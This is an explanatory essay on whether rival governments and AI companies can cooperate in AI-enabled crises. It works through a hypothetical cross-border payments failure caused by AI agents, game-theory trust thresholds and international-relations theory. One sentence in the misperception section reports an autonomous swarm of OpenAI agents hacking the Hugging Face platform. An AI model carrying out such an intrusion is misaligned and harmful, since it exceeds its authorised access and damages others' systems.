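# Trust among governments and technology companies in international responses to AI-enabled crises

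## What trust means between governments and companies in an AI crisis

An AI system run by one company can do damage in many countries within hours. The governments of those countries then need information from the company. They often also need help from the government that has jurisdiction over the company, and that government may be a rival. Scholars of international relations and AI policy researchers disagree about what makes a joint response possible. Some expect parties that distrust each other to hide what they know and compete for advantage even while the damage spreads. Others think the same parties can cooperate if they share the danger, can check each other's statements and have institutions already in place.

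*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become possible only after a crisis. According to the paper, the United States and China put national advantage first, and private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. If that is right, governments will find out during an emergency, with few agreements in place, how far they can depend on each other.

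### A hypothetical payments failure

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A runs AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents check invoices and issue payment instructions for business customers abroad. At 08:00 one Friday they start to send contradictory instructions, and the company's engineers notice within the hour. By 11:00 the central banks of country B, a rival of A, and country C, an ally of A, see payments fail. By evening several thousand firms in B and C cannot pay wages. The central banks do not yet know that the agents are the cause, and the engineers do not know that wages are going unpaid.

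The response has five tasks: detection, notification, attribution, containment and recovery. No party in the story can do all of them.

Here, the company can detect one part of the crisis and the central banks the other. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". They assessed ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They concluded that for most types of incident, almost nobody but the developer can see the hazard, and the developer has the least incentive to report it. Those who could judge the harm cannot see the event that triggered it. Even their small sample includes exceptions. For example, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that no AI company's data would have revealed.

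The company can notify its customers and its own government, and A's government can warn B and C, though A's central bank might telephone its counterparts directly. The recipient must be able to use the warning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that laws requiring developers to report incidents presume a recipient who can attribute, contain and remedy them.

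Attribution means establishing which system, company or state caused an incident, and whether anyone intended it. The company's logs show which agents sent which instructions for which customer. They may not show whether that customer was working for a foreign intelligence service, which A's and B's own intelligence services would have to investigate. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. A could likewise warn B of an incident well before anyone knows whom to blame.

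The company controls most of the means of containment. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an AI provider can revoke access, isolate the servers that run a model, return to an earlier version, and restrict what agents may do. B and C can disconnect their own banks. Only A's government can order the company to stop, and only if A's law gives it that power. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios and found that some scenarios of lost control over an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could undo the response. No capability had more than two raters, and they present the numbers as an illustration.

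Recovery again requires both the banks' records of what they settled in B and C and the company's records of what its agents sent, because nobody can tell a false payment from a real one without both. Gomez and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from restoring first control, then the technical systems, and then society. The agents might be off by Saturday morning, but suppliers that did not receive a payment could keep failing for months.

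### Which events count as a crisis

An AI-enabled crisis is a fast-moving, serious harm or threat of harm that an AI system causes or worsens and that no single government or company can contain. The payments failure qualifies because A's company can stop the agents but cannot repair B's banking system.

Most AI incidents fall well short of this kind of crisis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that led to real harm as incidents, though it notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats incidents as events that can cascade into society-wide crises. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an "AI disaster" category that comes closer. According to *AI Incidents*, a page by the consultancy EWSolutions,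 such a disaster disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. But an OECD disaster can be purely local.

Speed also matters to the definition. OpenAI has disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition" because it doesn't begin at a particular moment. It may do more damage than many crises, but governments have time to debate it, commission studies and negotiate, whereas on the Friday in question they have only an afternoon.

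The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Wilkinson and colleagues, working from the 2025 edition, give examples that would amount to crises:

- Malicious use: a small group uses AI to engineer a pathogen that overwhelms health systems.
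- Malfunction: energy grids under AI control fail in a cascade that nobody intended.
- Systemic risk: the major AI providers fail simultaneously, and the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them stop working.

Under its systemic heading, the assessment's 2026 edition covers labour markets and human autonomy, which both change slowly, so the idea of a systemic *crisis* comes more from Wilkinson and colleagues than from the assessment. The kinds of crisis can also look alike from outside. An official in B who sees payments fail at 11:00 cannot tell sabotage from a software fault. Until she finds out, what she assumes depends largely on what she already thinks of A.

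### Trust, and what it is easily confused with

Trust is the expectation that another party will not exploit you when you depend on it and cannot fully check what it does. B depends on A in this way. To trace the false payments, B must tell A which of its banks failed and that its backup system did not start, information that any hostile intelligence service would want. B must also accept, for at least some hours, A's claim that the logs show a fault and nothing worse. Tuomas Forsberg, in the closing chapter of Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma's collection *Trust in International Relations* (2018), finds that most scholarly definitions share a similar core idea of trust as a belief, under uncertainty, that the other side will do what it should and does not mean to cheat or cause harm.

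Verification is checking what another party says or does by means that do not depend on its word. If B's engineers can read the company's logs for themselves, B needs less trust to act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the more one party monitors and constrains another, at least past some threshold, the less it trusts that party. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025), a game theory study, measures a player's trust by how much less it monitors its partner, whether or not the two cooperate. Scholars have not settled whether checking also reduces trust over time or helps it grow. Forsberg considers this the key difference between rational and psychological theories of trust.

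Reliance is broader than trust. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. B's banks relied on the company's software much as people rely on an alarm clock, and a broken clock only disappoints its owner. A's government can betray those who trust it to speak, because it can choose to keep quiet.

Baier also held that trust depends on the other party's goodwill, which would leave little room for trust between rival governments. Her critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead, arguing that the other party takes your interests into account because it wants the relationship to last. That suits governments better, but his critics object that it describes mere reliability, and a partner who behaves well out of self-interest may stop when that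 interest changes. This risk is perhaps tolerable in an emergency of a few days, but it is more serious for an arrangement that has to last for years.

Hardin describes trust as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. A government can therefore trust a rival to warn it fairly about payments without trusting what that rival says about missiles. Most philosophers add that the trusted party must be competent as well as willing. An honest ministry in country A will still mislead country B if nobody at the ministry can read the company's logs. This failure differs from exploitation, but country B may be unable to tell which has occurred.

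### Three relations, and one that surveys measure

Governments have to trust each other without a higher authority that could punish a betrayal in time. Government B fears that government A will use B's disclosures for its own ends, or publicly blame B to protect its own company.

A company's home government can order it to hand over its logs, while other governments have to ask. But even home governments are weaker than they look. Wilkinson and colleagues describe regulators that mostly lack the computing resources and technical staff to test advanced models themselves, and that depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Companies, in turn, fear lawsuits, lost customers and leaked trade secrets.

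Governments and companies may also have to trust an international organisation to keep secrets, treat A and B alike and understand the evidence. A company that would give its logs to A's regulator might refuse to give them to a body in which B has a seat.

These relations can change independently, but B may not see them as separate. If B regards the company as an arm of A's state, its distrust of A extends to everything the company's engineers tell it. Older scholarship offers limited help here. *Trust in International Relations* lists trust between leaders, within domestic politics, between institutions and state administrations, and in the multilateral system, but does not list companies as a separate level.

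Surveys of public trust measure how citizens judge institutions, mostly those of their own country. In a crisis, officials judge a foreign government, using intelligence reports and a record of past dealings. Citizens can despise their own government while its central bankers believe what a foreign colleague tells them. The same editors cite the 2017 Edelman Trust Barometer, a poll that found citizens' trust in government, business, NGOs and the media in crisis around the world, and separately claim that trust between states seems to be receding. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) call mistrust a defining trait of present international relations and point to the many countries that hedge by aligning with different powers at once.

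Public trust still affects a crisis response. Wilkinson and colleagues note that low trust strengthened resistance to emergency measures during COVID-19. But polls showing a decline in public trust are poor evidence that a government expects other governments to exploit it.

### How a cooperative response looks from outside

In a cooperative response, the parties notify each other, share evidence and coordinate containment. In a rivalrous response, they withhold facts, assign blame before enough evidence is available, hoard remedies or use the crisis to gain an advantage. For the payments failure, an observer could look for the following.

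| Task | Cooperative response | Rivalrous response |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company and the central banks compare logs with failed payments the same day | Each side investigates alone and refuses the other access |
| Notification | A warns B and C as soon as its company reports | B learns the cause from the press |
| Attribution | Governments exchange evidence before they accuse anyone | A minister names a culprit before investigators have the logs |
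| Containment | The parties agree on when to switch the agents off | A shields its own banks and leaves B's exposed |
| Recovery | Every affected country gets the corrected records | A gives them to its ally C and asks B for a concession |

Real responses will often be mixed. A government can send technical data to a rival at noon and denounce it on television at six.

None of these signs measures trust directly. Forsberg warns that parties sometimes cooperate because they have no choice, and that parties who do trust each other may have no occasion to cooperate. He thinks better indicators are the absence of oversight and hedging, meaning that a party neither supervises its partner nor keeps a fallback in case the partner lets it down. So if B passes its data to A while preparing to cut the company off for good, B has cooperated without much trust. Cooperation alone therefore cannot prove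 that trust caused a good response.

### The assurance game

Game theorists use the assurance game to model two parties who would both like to cooperate but are unsure of each other. *ISSA Proceedings 2010* (2010) ranks the outcomes for each side, from best to worst, as mutual cooperation, defecting while the other cooperates, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side instead does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

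In this game, the governments of A and B each either disclose what they know and coordinate, or withhold it. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for one side, and the game is the same for both.

| | The other side discloses | The other side withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **You disclose** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **You withhold** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

R, the payoff when both governments share information, is higher than T, the payoff for receiving information without sharing any, because neither government can end the crisis alone and each needs a working partner more than free information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar case under calmer conditions, in which competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data because all of them gain from it. S is B's payoff when it reveals its failed banks and A stays silent and exploits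 the list.

Now let p be the probability, in your own estimate, that the other side will disclose. If you disclose, you expect

pR + (1 − p)S = 4p + 0 = 4p.

If you withhold, you expect

pT + (1 − p)P = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Disclosing is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P.

Collect the terms in p on one side and the terms in (1 − p) on the other:

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperating is your own better choice:

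p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

R − T, here 1, is what you gain by disclosing to a partner who also discloses. P − S, here 2, is what you lose by disclosing to one who withholds. Since the possible loss is twice the possible gain, disclosing is worthwhile only if the odds that your partner will disclose are at least two to one.

Suppose each government puts the other's chance of disclosing at 60%. Disclosing is then worth 2.4 and withholding 2.6, so both withhold and get 2 each, although both wanted the outcome worth 4. At 80%, the values are 3.2 and 2.8, and both disclose. A government that has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, withholds. The two governments' estimates can also differ. If A's estimate is 80% and B's is 50%, A discloses, B withholds, and A gets 0.

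In this model, a fall in trust matters only when it lowers p below the threshold. The more both sides gain from joint cooperation, the lower the threshold and the less trust they need. FAO's *Heterogeneous situations with PD, AG, and CG players* also describes this inverse relation. If one side gains so much from the other's harm that T exceeds R, no amount of trust will make that side disclose.

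The model is limited because it treats p as given, when governments can change each other's estimates. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. If A hands over its company's first logs at 10:00, before B has asked and at some commercial cost, B has a reason to raise its estimate. A game with a single simultaneous move leaves out such signals, as well as partial disclosures, such as telling B when the agents will go off while keeping the customer's name secret.

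It also treats each government as a single actor, although the central banks of A and B may be well above the threshold and their foreign ministries well below it. It leaves out the company too, and A's government cannot disclose what its company has not yet reported. When B hears nothing from A at noon on Friday, it cannot know whether A is withholding the facts or never received them. B may then lower its estimate of A when A is silent only because the company has not reported.

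## The view that responses turn rivalrous without trust

Theorists of mistrust expect a government that hears nothing from a rival during an emergency to assume the worst. They also expect the rival to foresee that reaction and stay silent because of it, so two governments that would both gain from sharing information end up working against each other. If they are right, trust has to exist before the crisis, because officials cannot build it in a few hours while payment systems are failing.

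Some analysts apply the same condition to relations between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 and committed to further talks on AI safety. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, called the meeting a success but did not expect it to solve much. "The substance will come only after mutual trust is built," he said (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He thought later meetings could take up more sensitive issues, such as AI weapons. He also saw room to cooperate on some common interests before that trust is built, so his position is milder than the theory that responses turn rivalrous without trust.

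### How suspicion feeds on itself

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that are content with what they have still fail to reach goals they know they share. His answer starts from the lack of any authority that can make and enforce international law. Each state must protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so make other states less safe. Those states then acquire arms and allies and come to see the first state as hostile, as Jervis (2001) describes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*. Even if a state is sure of a rival's good intentions today, it has to consider that they may change, and the rival cannot credibly promise that they won't.

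Suppose country A develops an AI model that finds weaknesses in its own banks' software. The same model would find weaknesses in country B's, so B builds one too and bars A's companies from its ministries. A takes this as a sign that B is planning something hostile. By the time the payment agents fail a few years later, each government has collected many apparent signs of the other's hostility, although neither wanted a fight. Jervis expects governments in this position to suspect that friendly gestures are meant to make them lower their guard. An early offer from A to share its company's logs might therefore make B more suspicious.

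Jervis put much of this down to psychology and errors of judgement. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, gave the argument a form in which nobody has to make a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, restate it as a game between players of two types. A "normal" player prefers mutual cooperation, as in the assurance game. A "bad" player takes the aggressive action whatever the other does. Mistrust, written μ, is the probability you assign to the other player being bad. If normal governments disclose and bad ones withhold, the chance of disclosure is p = 1 − μ, and with the illustrative payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) both can disclose only if

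μ ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

So a suspicion slightly above one in three is enough to rule out cooperation between two governments that both want it. Below that limit they can cooperate, but each may still withhold simply because it expects the other to.

Chen has good reason to insist that trust be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that A is trustworthy, but A sees a 40% chance that B is bad. A withholds, and B, knowing A's doubts, expects this and withholds too, even though it trusts A's character.

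The limit also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes of opinion. At an expected chance of cooperation of 0.70, disclosing is worth 4 × 0.70 = 2.8 and withholding 2 + 0.70 = 2.7, so a government discloses. At 0.60 it withholds, as in the earlier example. The crisis is the same in both cases, and the drop might come from a story in B's newspapers about A's spies. A drop of the same size from 0.95 to 0.85 would not change the decision, and a government that starts at 0.50 already withholds, so the theory predicts the most trouble for pairs of governments that trust each other just enough to disclose. Once A learns that B has fallen below the limit, A must also expect B to withhold, so A's own estimate collapses.

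Such mistrust can last a long time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that members of African ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily report lower trust today. They also cite studies that link past conflict to later distrust. These studies measure trust among people and ethnic groups, so they are only indirect evidence about foreign ministries, but they suggest that a few good meetings may not undo a bad history.

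### From mistrust to rivalry

The simplest way for mistrust to spoil a response is to keep a government from sharing a warning. At 10:00 on the Friday of the payments failure, A's regulator learns that the agents have a flaw that the company cannot repair before Saturday. A warning would let B disconnect its banks, but it would also tell B's intelligence service that every business using the agents, including hundreds in A, is open to interference for a day. If A expects B to exploit this, it withholds the warning until the flaw is repaired. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, which makes it easier for A to do so. When B finds out on Saturday that A knew about the flaw on Friday, it has a new reason to distrust A. According to Chen, China sees an American "zero sum" mindset, meaning a wish to widen the gap between the two countries, as the main problem in the AI competition.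 An official in Beijing who believes this has reason to fear that Washington would treat news of a Chinese AI failure as an opportunity.

Mistrust can also make an accident look like an attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call it misperception when one side takes a peaceful action and the other sees a hostile one, and they speculate that this is more likely for covert and cyber operations, which are hard to observe. Their model shows how much depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Say B starts with a 10% suspicion that A is hostile. From outside, one in five ordinary faults at A's company looks like sabotage, and real sabotage always does. When B sees something that looks like sabotage, its suspicion rises to

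0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.36,

which is over the limit of one third, and B stops cooperating. Had B started at 5%, the same sum would give 0.21 and B would have stayed on the line. The fault and the evidence are identical.

AI agents make this confusion more likely because they can do things that look deliberate but that no person decided to do. In July 2026, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government platform instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the US government, an American company or nobody had intended it.

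The mistake does more harm if the other side never learns of it. A sees only that B has cut off its company and accused it of sabotage, and takes this as hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two well-meaning players who meet repeatedly eventually learn to cooperate if both can see when a misreading has happened, but that a single misreading can start a conflict that never ends if it stays private.

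Suppose A does send its company's logs, and they show a software fault. B's analysts point out that A had six hours to edit them. The objection is reasonable. *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (Chesterman, 2026), a United Nations University brief, notes that generative AI makes fabrication easier and verification harder. B also has few neutral experts to consult. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, private companies control most technical evaluations of model behaviour, and only a handful of AI security institutes can check them independently. The United States and China already have a dispute of this kind over American accusations that Chinese firms copied US models, which China calls "groundless". In the payments case, A and B would run separate investigations and blame different culprits, and a minister who had named one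 on television would find it hard to change his mind.

Hoarding comes last, once somebody has a remedy. On Saturday morning the company finishes a patch. A gives it to its own banks and those of its ally C, but makes B wait, because some of A's firms have not installed the patch yet and anyone who studies it can work out the flaw it repairs. A might also hold back the computing power that B needs to rebuild its payment records, or access to an AI model that is good at finding errors in them. B, expecting this, will have bought more chips than it needs and kept its own fixes secret. This can happen even if neither government wishes the other harm, as long as each doubts that the other would share in time. The same doubt was present in the scramble for vaccines during COVID-19.

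### Signs that trust between states has eroded

No index tracks how far governments expect to exploit one another. Those who think that trust has fallen rely on substitutes.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy McKinsey, is the broadest of these. It combines 41 metrics from 2012 to 2024 across trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate, health, and peace and security, with each set to 1 in 2020. Some metrics count acts of cooperation, such as peacekeeping operations, while others record outcomes, such as life expectancy, that also depend on many other factors. The overall level hardly changed from previous years. Cooperation in innovation and technology rose by about 3%, mainly through data flows and trade in IT goods and services. The metrics closest to global institutions fell most. By the end of 2024, peacekeeping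 activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid were all more than 20% below their 2019 levels, and every peace and security metric was below its pre-pandemic level.

In September 2025, the Forum also asked members of its expert councils about cooperation. Of 171 respondents, 85% said 2025 was "less cooperative" or "much less cooperative" than 2024, and 87% said the same about innovation and technology. The 799 business executives in a separate survey were also pessimistic, but 57% of them did not think overall conditions for their companies had worsened. The experts' answers do not necessarily contradict the steady index, because the index stops in 2024 and the experts were comparing 2025 with that year.

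None of this measures trust. If anything, the steady index counts against the view that trust must come first, because cooperation continued despite what the Forum describes as persistently high mistrust, often in small groups of countries with clear shared national interests. A defender of the view could answer that such groups choose their members, whereas an AI failure affects whoever uses the system, so B's banks stop paying wages whether or not B belongs to any group with A.

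US withdrawals from international bodies are easier to observe. Chatham House lists departures from climate accords, human rights systems and the World Health Organization, and argues that they have undermined existing institutions. The World Economic Forum adds that the United States is not party to the May 2025 Pandemic Agreement or the UN cybercrime convention that opened for signature that October. The withdrawals do not reveal the government's motives, which could include the cost of membership or pressure from voters as well as distrust of the other members. In a crisis, the motive may matter less than the lost contacts, because health officials who no longer attend WHO meetings know fewer foreign colleagues to call.

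The United States has meanwhile built its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chains that AI needs, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, counts seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The EU joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The founding text commits its signatories to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Pax Silica Declaration*, 2025).

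Chatham House sees Pax Silica as a sign that the alliance between the United States and Europe, once rooted in democratic principles, is turning into a "coalition of capabilities" in which members exchange economic benefits. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative's aim as a political and material perimeter around the semiconductor sector. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. In a statement carried by The Tribune, the US State Department maintains that it does not seek to isolate anyone.

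Pax Silica's list of signatories shows which countries want secure supplies of chips and minerals, but it isn't evidence that they trust each other less than they used to. Chatham House's reading also fits the founding members poorly, since only one of the seven that ITIF lists is in Europe. Chatham House itself mentions AI scholar Anton Leicht's view that a coalition built on interests may eventually prove stronger than one built on values. Pax Silica is better evidence about its members' relations with countries outside it. If a crisis made computing power scarce, both the members and China would already know whom the members meant to supply first.

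Chesterman argues that international cooperation needs shared facts, a minimum of trust and the possibility of reasoned disagreement, and that digital platforms and generative AI are wearing these away. He also argues that manipulation distorts what people think others believe, so they can underestimate support for acting together. Two governments in the assurance game make the same error if both would disclose but each puts the other's chance of disclosing at 50%. However, his brief is a policy argument and does not measure trust between states. It is also mostly about societies, and officials such as central bankers have sources other than social media.

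The same limit applies to polls of citizens, such as the Edelman Trust Barometer. It found that trust in the United Nations fell in 23 of 27 countries between 2021 and 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's in store for the future of multilateralism?*.

### Whether mistrust or conflicting interests do the damage

The reversal at 0.60 depends on both governments choosing simultaneously. In a real incident, one will often move first, and the other can see what it did. Let p now be the chance that B is trustworthy. If A discloses first, a trustworthy B also discloses and A gets 4, while an untrustworthy B leaves A with 0. If A withholds, so does B, and A gets 2. A therefore discloses whenever 4p ≥ 2, which lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half, so a government at 0.60 now discloses. But B has to read the disclosure correctly. If a trustworthy B mistakes one honest disclosure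 in five for a trick, A can expect only 4 × 0.8 × 0.60 = 1.92, and withholds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that taking turns favours peace when misreadings are unlikely.

Mistrust may also be correct. Kydd, who did much to formalise the theory, argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. On his account, a government that trusted its rival more would often have lost more. In his model, spirals between two parties that both want only security are a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree, finding that such spirals can be quite likely when the parties meet repeatedly and misreadings stay private, even if misreadings are very rare.

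Low trust could then be a symptom of interests that really do conflict. Of the five conditions that favour cooperation in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, only one is about expectations of the other side. The remaining four are payoffs: a low cost of being exploited, a small gain from exploiting, a large gain from mutual cooperation and a high cost when neither cooperates. Change one payoff in the payments case and trust stops mattering. Suppose that withholding while the other side discloses is worth T = 5, more than the 4 from joint disclosure, because B's records would help A's company to take over B's payments market. Disclosing is still worth 4p, but withholding is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, and the trust threshold becomes

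p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2.

A threshold of 2 cannot be met, because no probability exceeds 1. Even if A is certain that B will disclose, A gets 5 by withholding and 4 by disclosing, so building confidence would not change A's choice. The switch to this prisoner's dilemma happens at T = 4, where the threshold reaches 1 and A needs to be completely sure that B will disclose.

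It is unclear how common the T = 5 case would be in AI crises. Chatham House describes the United States and China as racing to build an AI so capable that no rival could match the advantage it confers. A government that thinks in those terms may welcome anything that sets its rival back. But wanting to win the race does not always give a government a reason to welcome a rival's emergency. For example, a bank failure in B that spreads to A's exporters would harm A without extending its lead in AI.

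The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Jervis warns that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that scholars have to go to the archives to tell which. A's silence at noon on Friday is what one would expect if T = 3 and A's estimate is 0.60, but also if T = 5 and A's estimate is 0.95. The right response differs completely, because reassurance could persuade A to talk in the first case, while in the second A would take B's disclosures and say nothing.

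Those who put trust first reply that mistrust affects how the parties judge their payoffs. If A's officials fear what B will do with the shared logs a year from now, they might value joint disclosure at 2.5 instead of 4. With T still at 3, the threshold rises to 2 / (−0.5 + 2) = 1.33. Because this is above 1, A withholds even if it is certain that B will cooperate today. An observer would record a conflict of interests, although it came from A's fear about what B would do later.

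The political scientist Brian Rathbun goes further, tracing attitudes towards international institutions to basic beliefs about whether other people are generally trustworthy. His account of the League of Nations comes close to testing this, because the American politicians who fought over the League after the First World War were all judging the interests of the same country. President Woodrow Wilson wanted collective security for everyone. His conservative opponents preferred "cooperation with a smaller group" of similar countries, as Rathbun puts it in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* Differences in trust could explain the split, although party rivalry might explain some of it too.

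No evidence could count against this reply if it treats every clash of interests as hidden mistrust. Jervis allows for a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in power or their own security demands put safety out of reach. Better understanding would not help them much. The two explanations make different predictions about how a government will act once it has good evidence that its fears are unfounded. If A learns that B cannot misuse the logs and still refuses to share them, fear of misuse does not explain A's refusal.

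## The view that shared danger and verification can replace trust

In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", whereas George Chen expected substance to come only after mutual trust. In Sun's view, the two governments would only have to acknowledge that they are vulnerable to the same things. Designated contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would then help each side find out what had happened and what the other intended before either miscalculated.

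Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists dangers that no country can handle alone, including AI-related biological risks, terrorist use of AI and deepfakes. He wants China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" even while they compete. His colleague at Tsinghua, Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, considers strategic mutual trust in AI unrealistic for now and proposes narrow cooperation instead, such as exchanging information about AI failures and keeping communication lines open in a crisis. The view also has American supporters, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who argued in China Daily (2026) that reducing shared AI risks requires neither broad trust nor a compromise on national interests. Taiyi Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*,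 makes a related argument about the whole relationship, that both countries have reason to hold back because their economies depend so heavily on each other.

Xiao also gives a good reason to doubt this view. The two countries already share many worries about AI, but these have rarely led to practical cooperation, because officials first ask whether a proposal helps the other side. Anyone who thinks shared danger is enough has to explain how governments that keep asking this question could still exchange facts.

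### Institutions for selfish governments

The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), begins by assuming that governments care only about their own interests. He compares them to people who trade used cars, an example he takes from the economist George Akerlof. The seller knows whether the car is defective and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers less than a good car is worth, and owners of good cars keep them even when a sale would have benefited both sides. In the payments failure, country A is in the seller's position. Its company's logs may be genuine, but country B can't tell and gives them little weight, so A has little reason to take the risk of sharing them.

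A wary buyer may still buy a car from a dealer with a reputation to protect. Keohane thinks international institutions do something similar for governments, making cooperation more sensible "by lowering the likelihood of being double-crossed". They set standards by which members can judge one another's conduct, and they bring officials together often enough to talk frankly. Some have a secretariat that gives every member the same information. They also link issues, so a government that deceives others about one matter can expect to suffer for it in another.

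Keohane cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1960 how the United States could prove to the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling concluded that telling the truth would not be enough and that the United States would need some way to authenticate the facts, which in practice meant letting outsiders monitor it. Keohane adds that other governments discount the promises of a closed government because they cannot see how seriously its officials take those promises, while the intentions of a government that leaks constantly are easier to judge.

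Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, extended the argument to military rivals. Realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other. Keohane and Martin argued that states that plan for the worst case give up good outcomes to avoid terrible ones, and that better information lets them give up less. They were answering John Mearsheimer, a realist who considered the influence of institutions minimal, and they agreed with him that the matter needed more empirical work. They expected neither cooperation nor institutions where governments have no significant interests in common, as in the case of T = 5, in which A gains more from exploiting B than from working with it.

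Reputation does not replace trust, because a good reputation makes others expect honest conduct where they cannot check it, which is close to the definition of trust. In the assurance game, reputation raises p, the estimated chance that the other side will disclose. Monitoring and insurance instead make disclosure worthwhile at a lower p.

### How far the threshold can fall

The trust threshold in the game was

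p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

S is what a government gets if it discloses and the other side withholds. Suppose that B can check within the hour whether A is really sharing its logs. If A is not, B can stop after naming two of its failed banks instead of forty. Or suppose that several central banks have agreed in advance to lend to any bank that suffers because its government disclosed a weakness. Either arrangement might raise S from 0 to 1, and the threshold falls to

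p* = (2 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* has an example of such insurance from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. A proposed "safety net" would have guaranteed white residents who left the country a fair price for their property. Jervis expected more of them to stay, since nobody would need to rush out ahead of the others. Keohane warns that insured people may take less care. B's banks might put off building a backup system if they know someone will lend to them.

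P is what each government gets if both withhold. If the false payments spread until A's exporters go unpaid as well, joint silence becomes worse for everyone and P falls from 2 to 1. With S at 0 again, the threshold is

p* = (1 − 0) / (1 + 1) = 1/2.

The two changes can also occur together. If the danger lowers P to 1 and a safeguard half as strong as before raises S to 0.5, then

p* = (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1/3.

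| What changes | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Verification or insurance limits the loss from being exploited | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The crisis hurts both sides if nobody manages it | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The crisis hurts both sides and a weaker safeguard is in place | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Two governments that each see a 60% chance of the other disclosing withhold in the original game but disclose in the other three, even though neither's opinion of the other has improved. In the last game, even an estimate of 40% is enough, because disclosing is worth 4 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.9 and withholding is worth 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.8.

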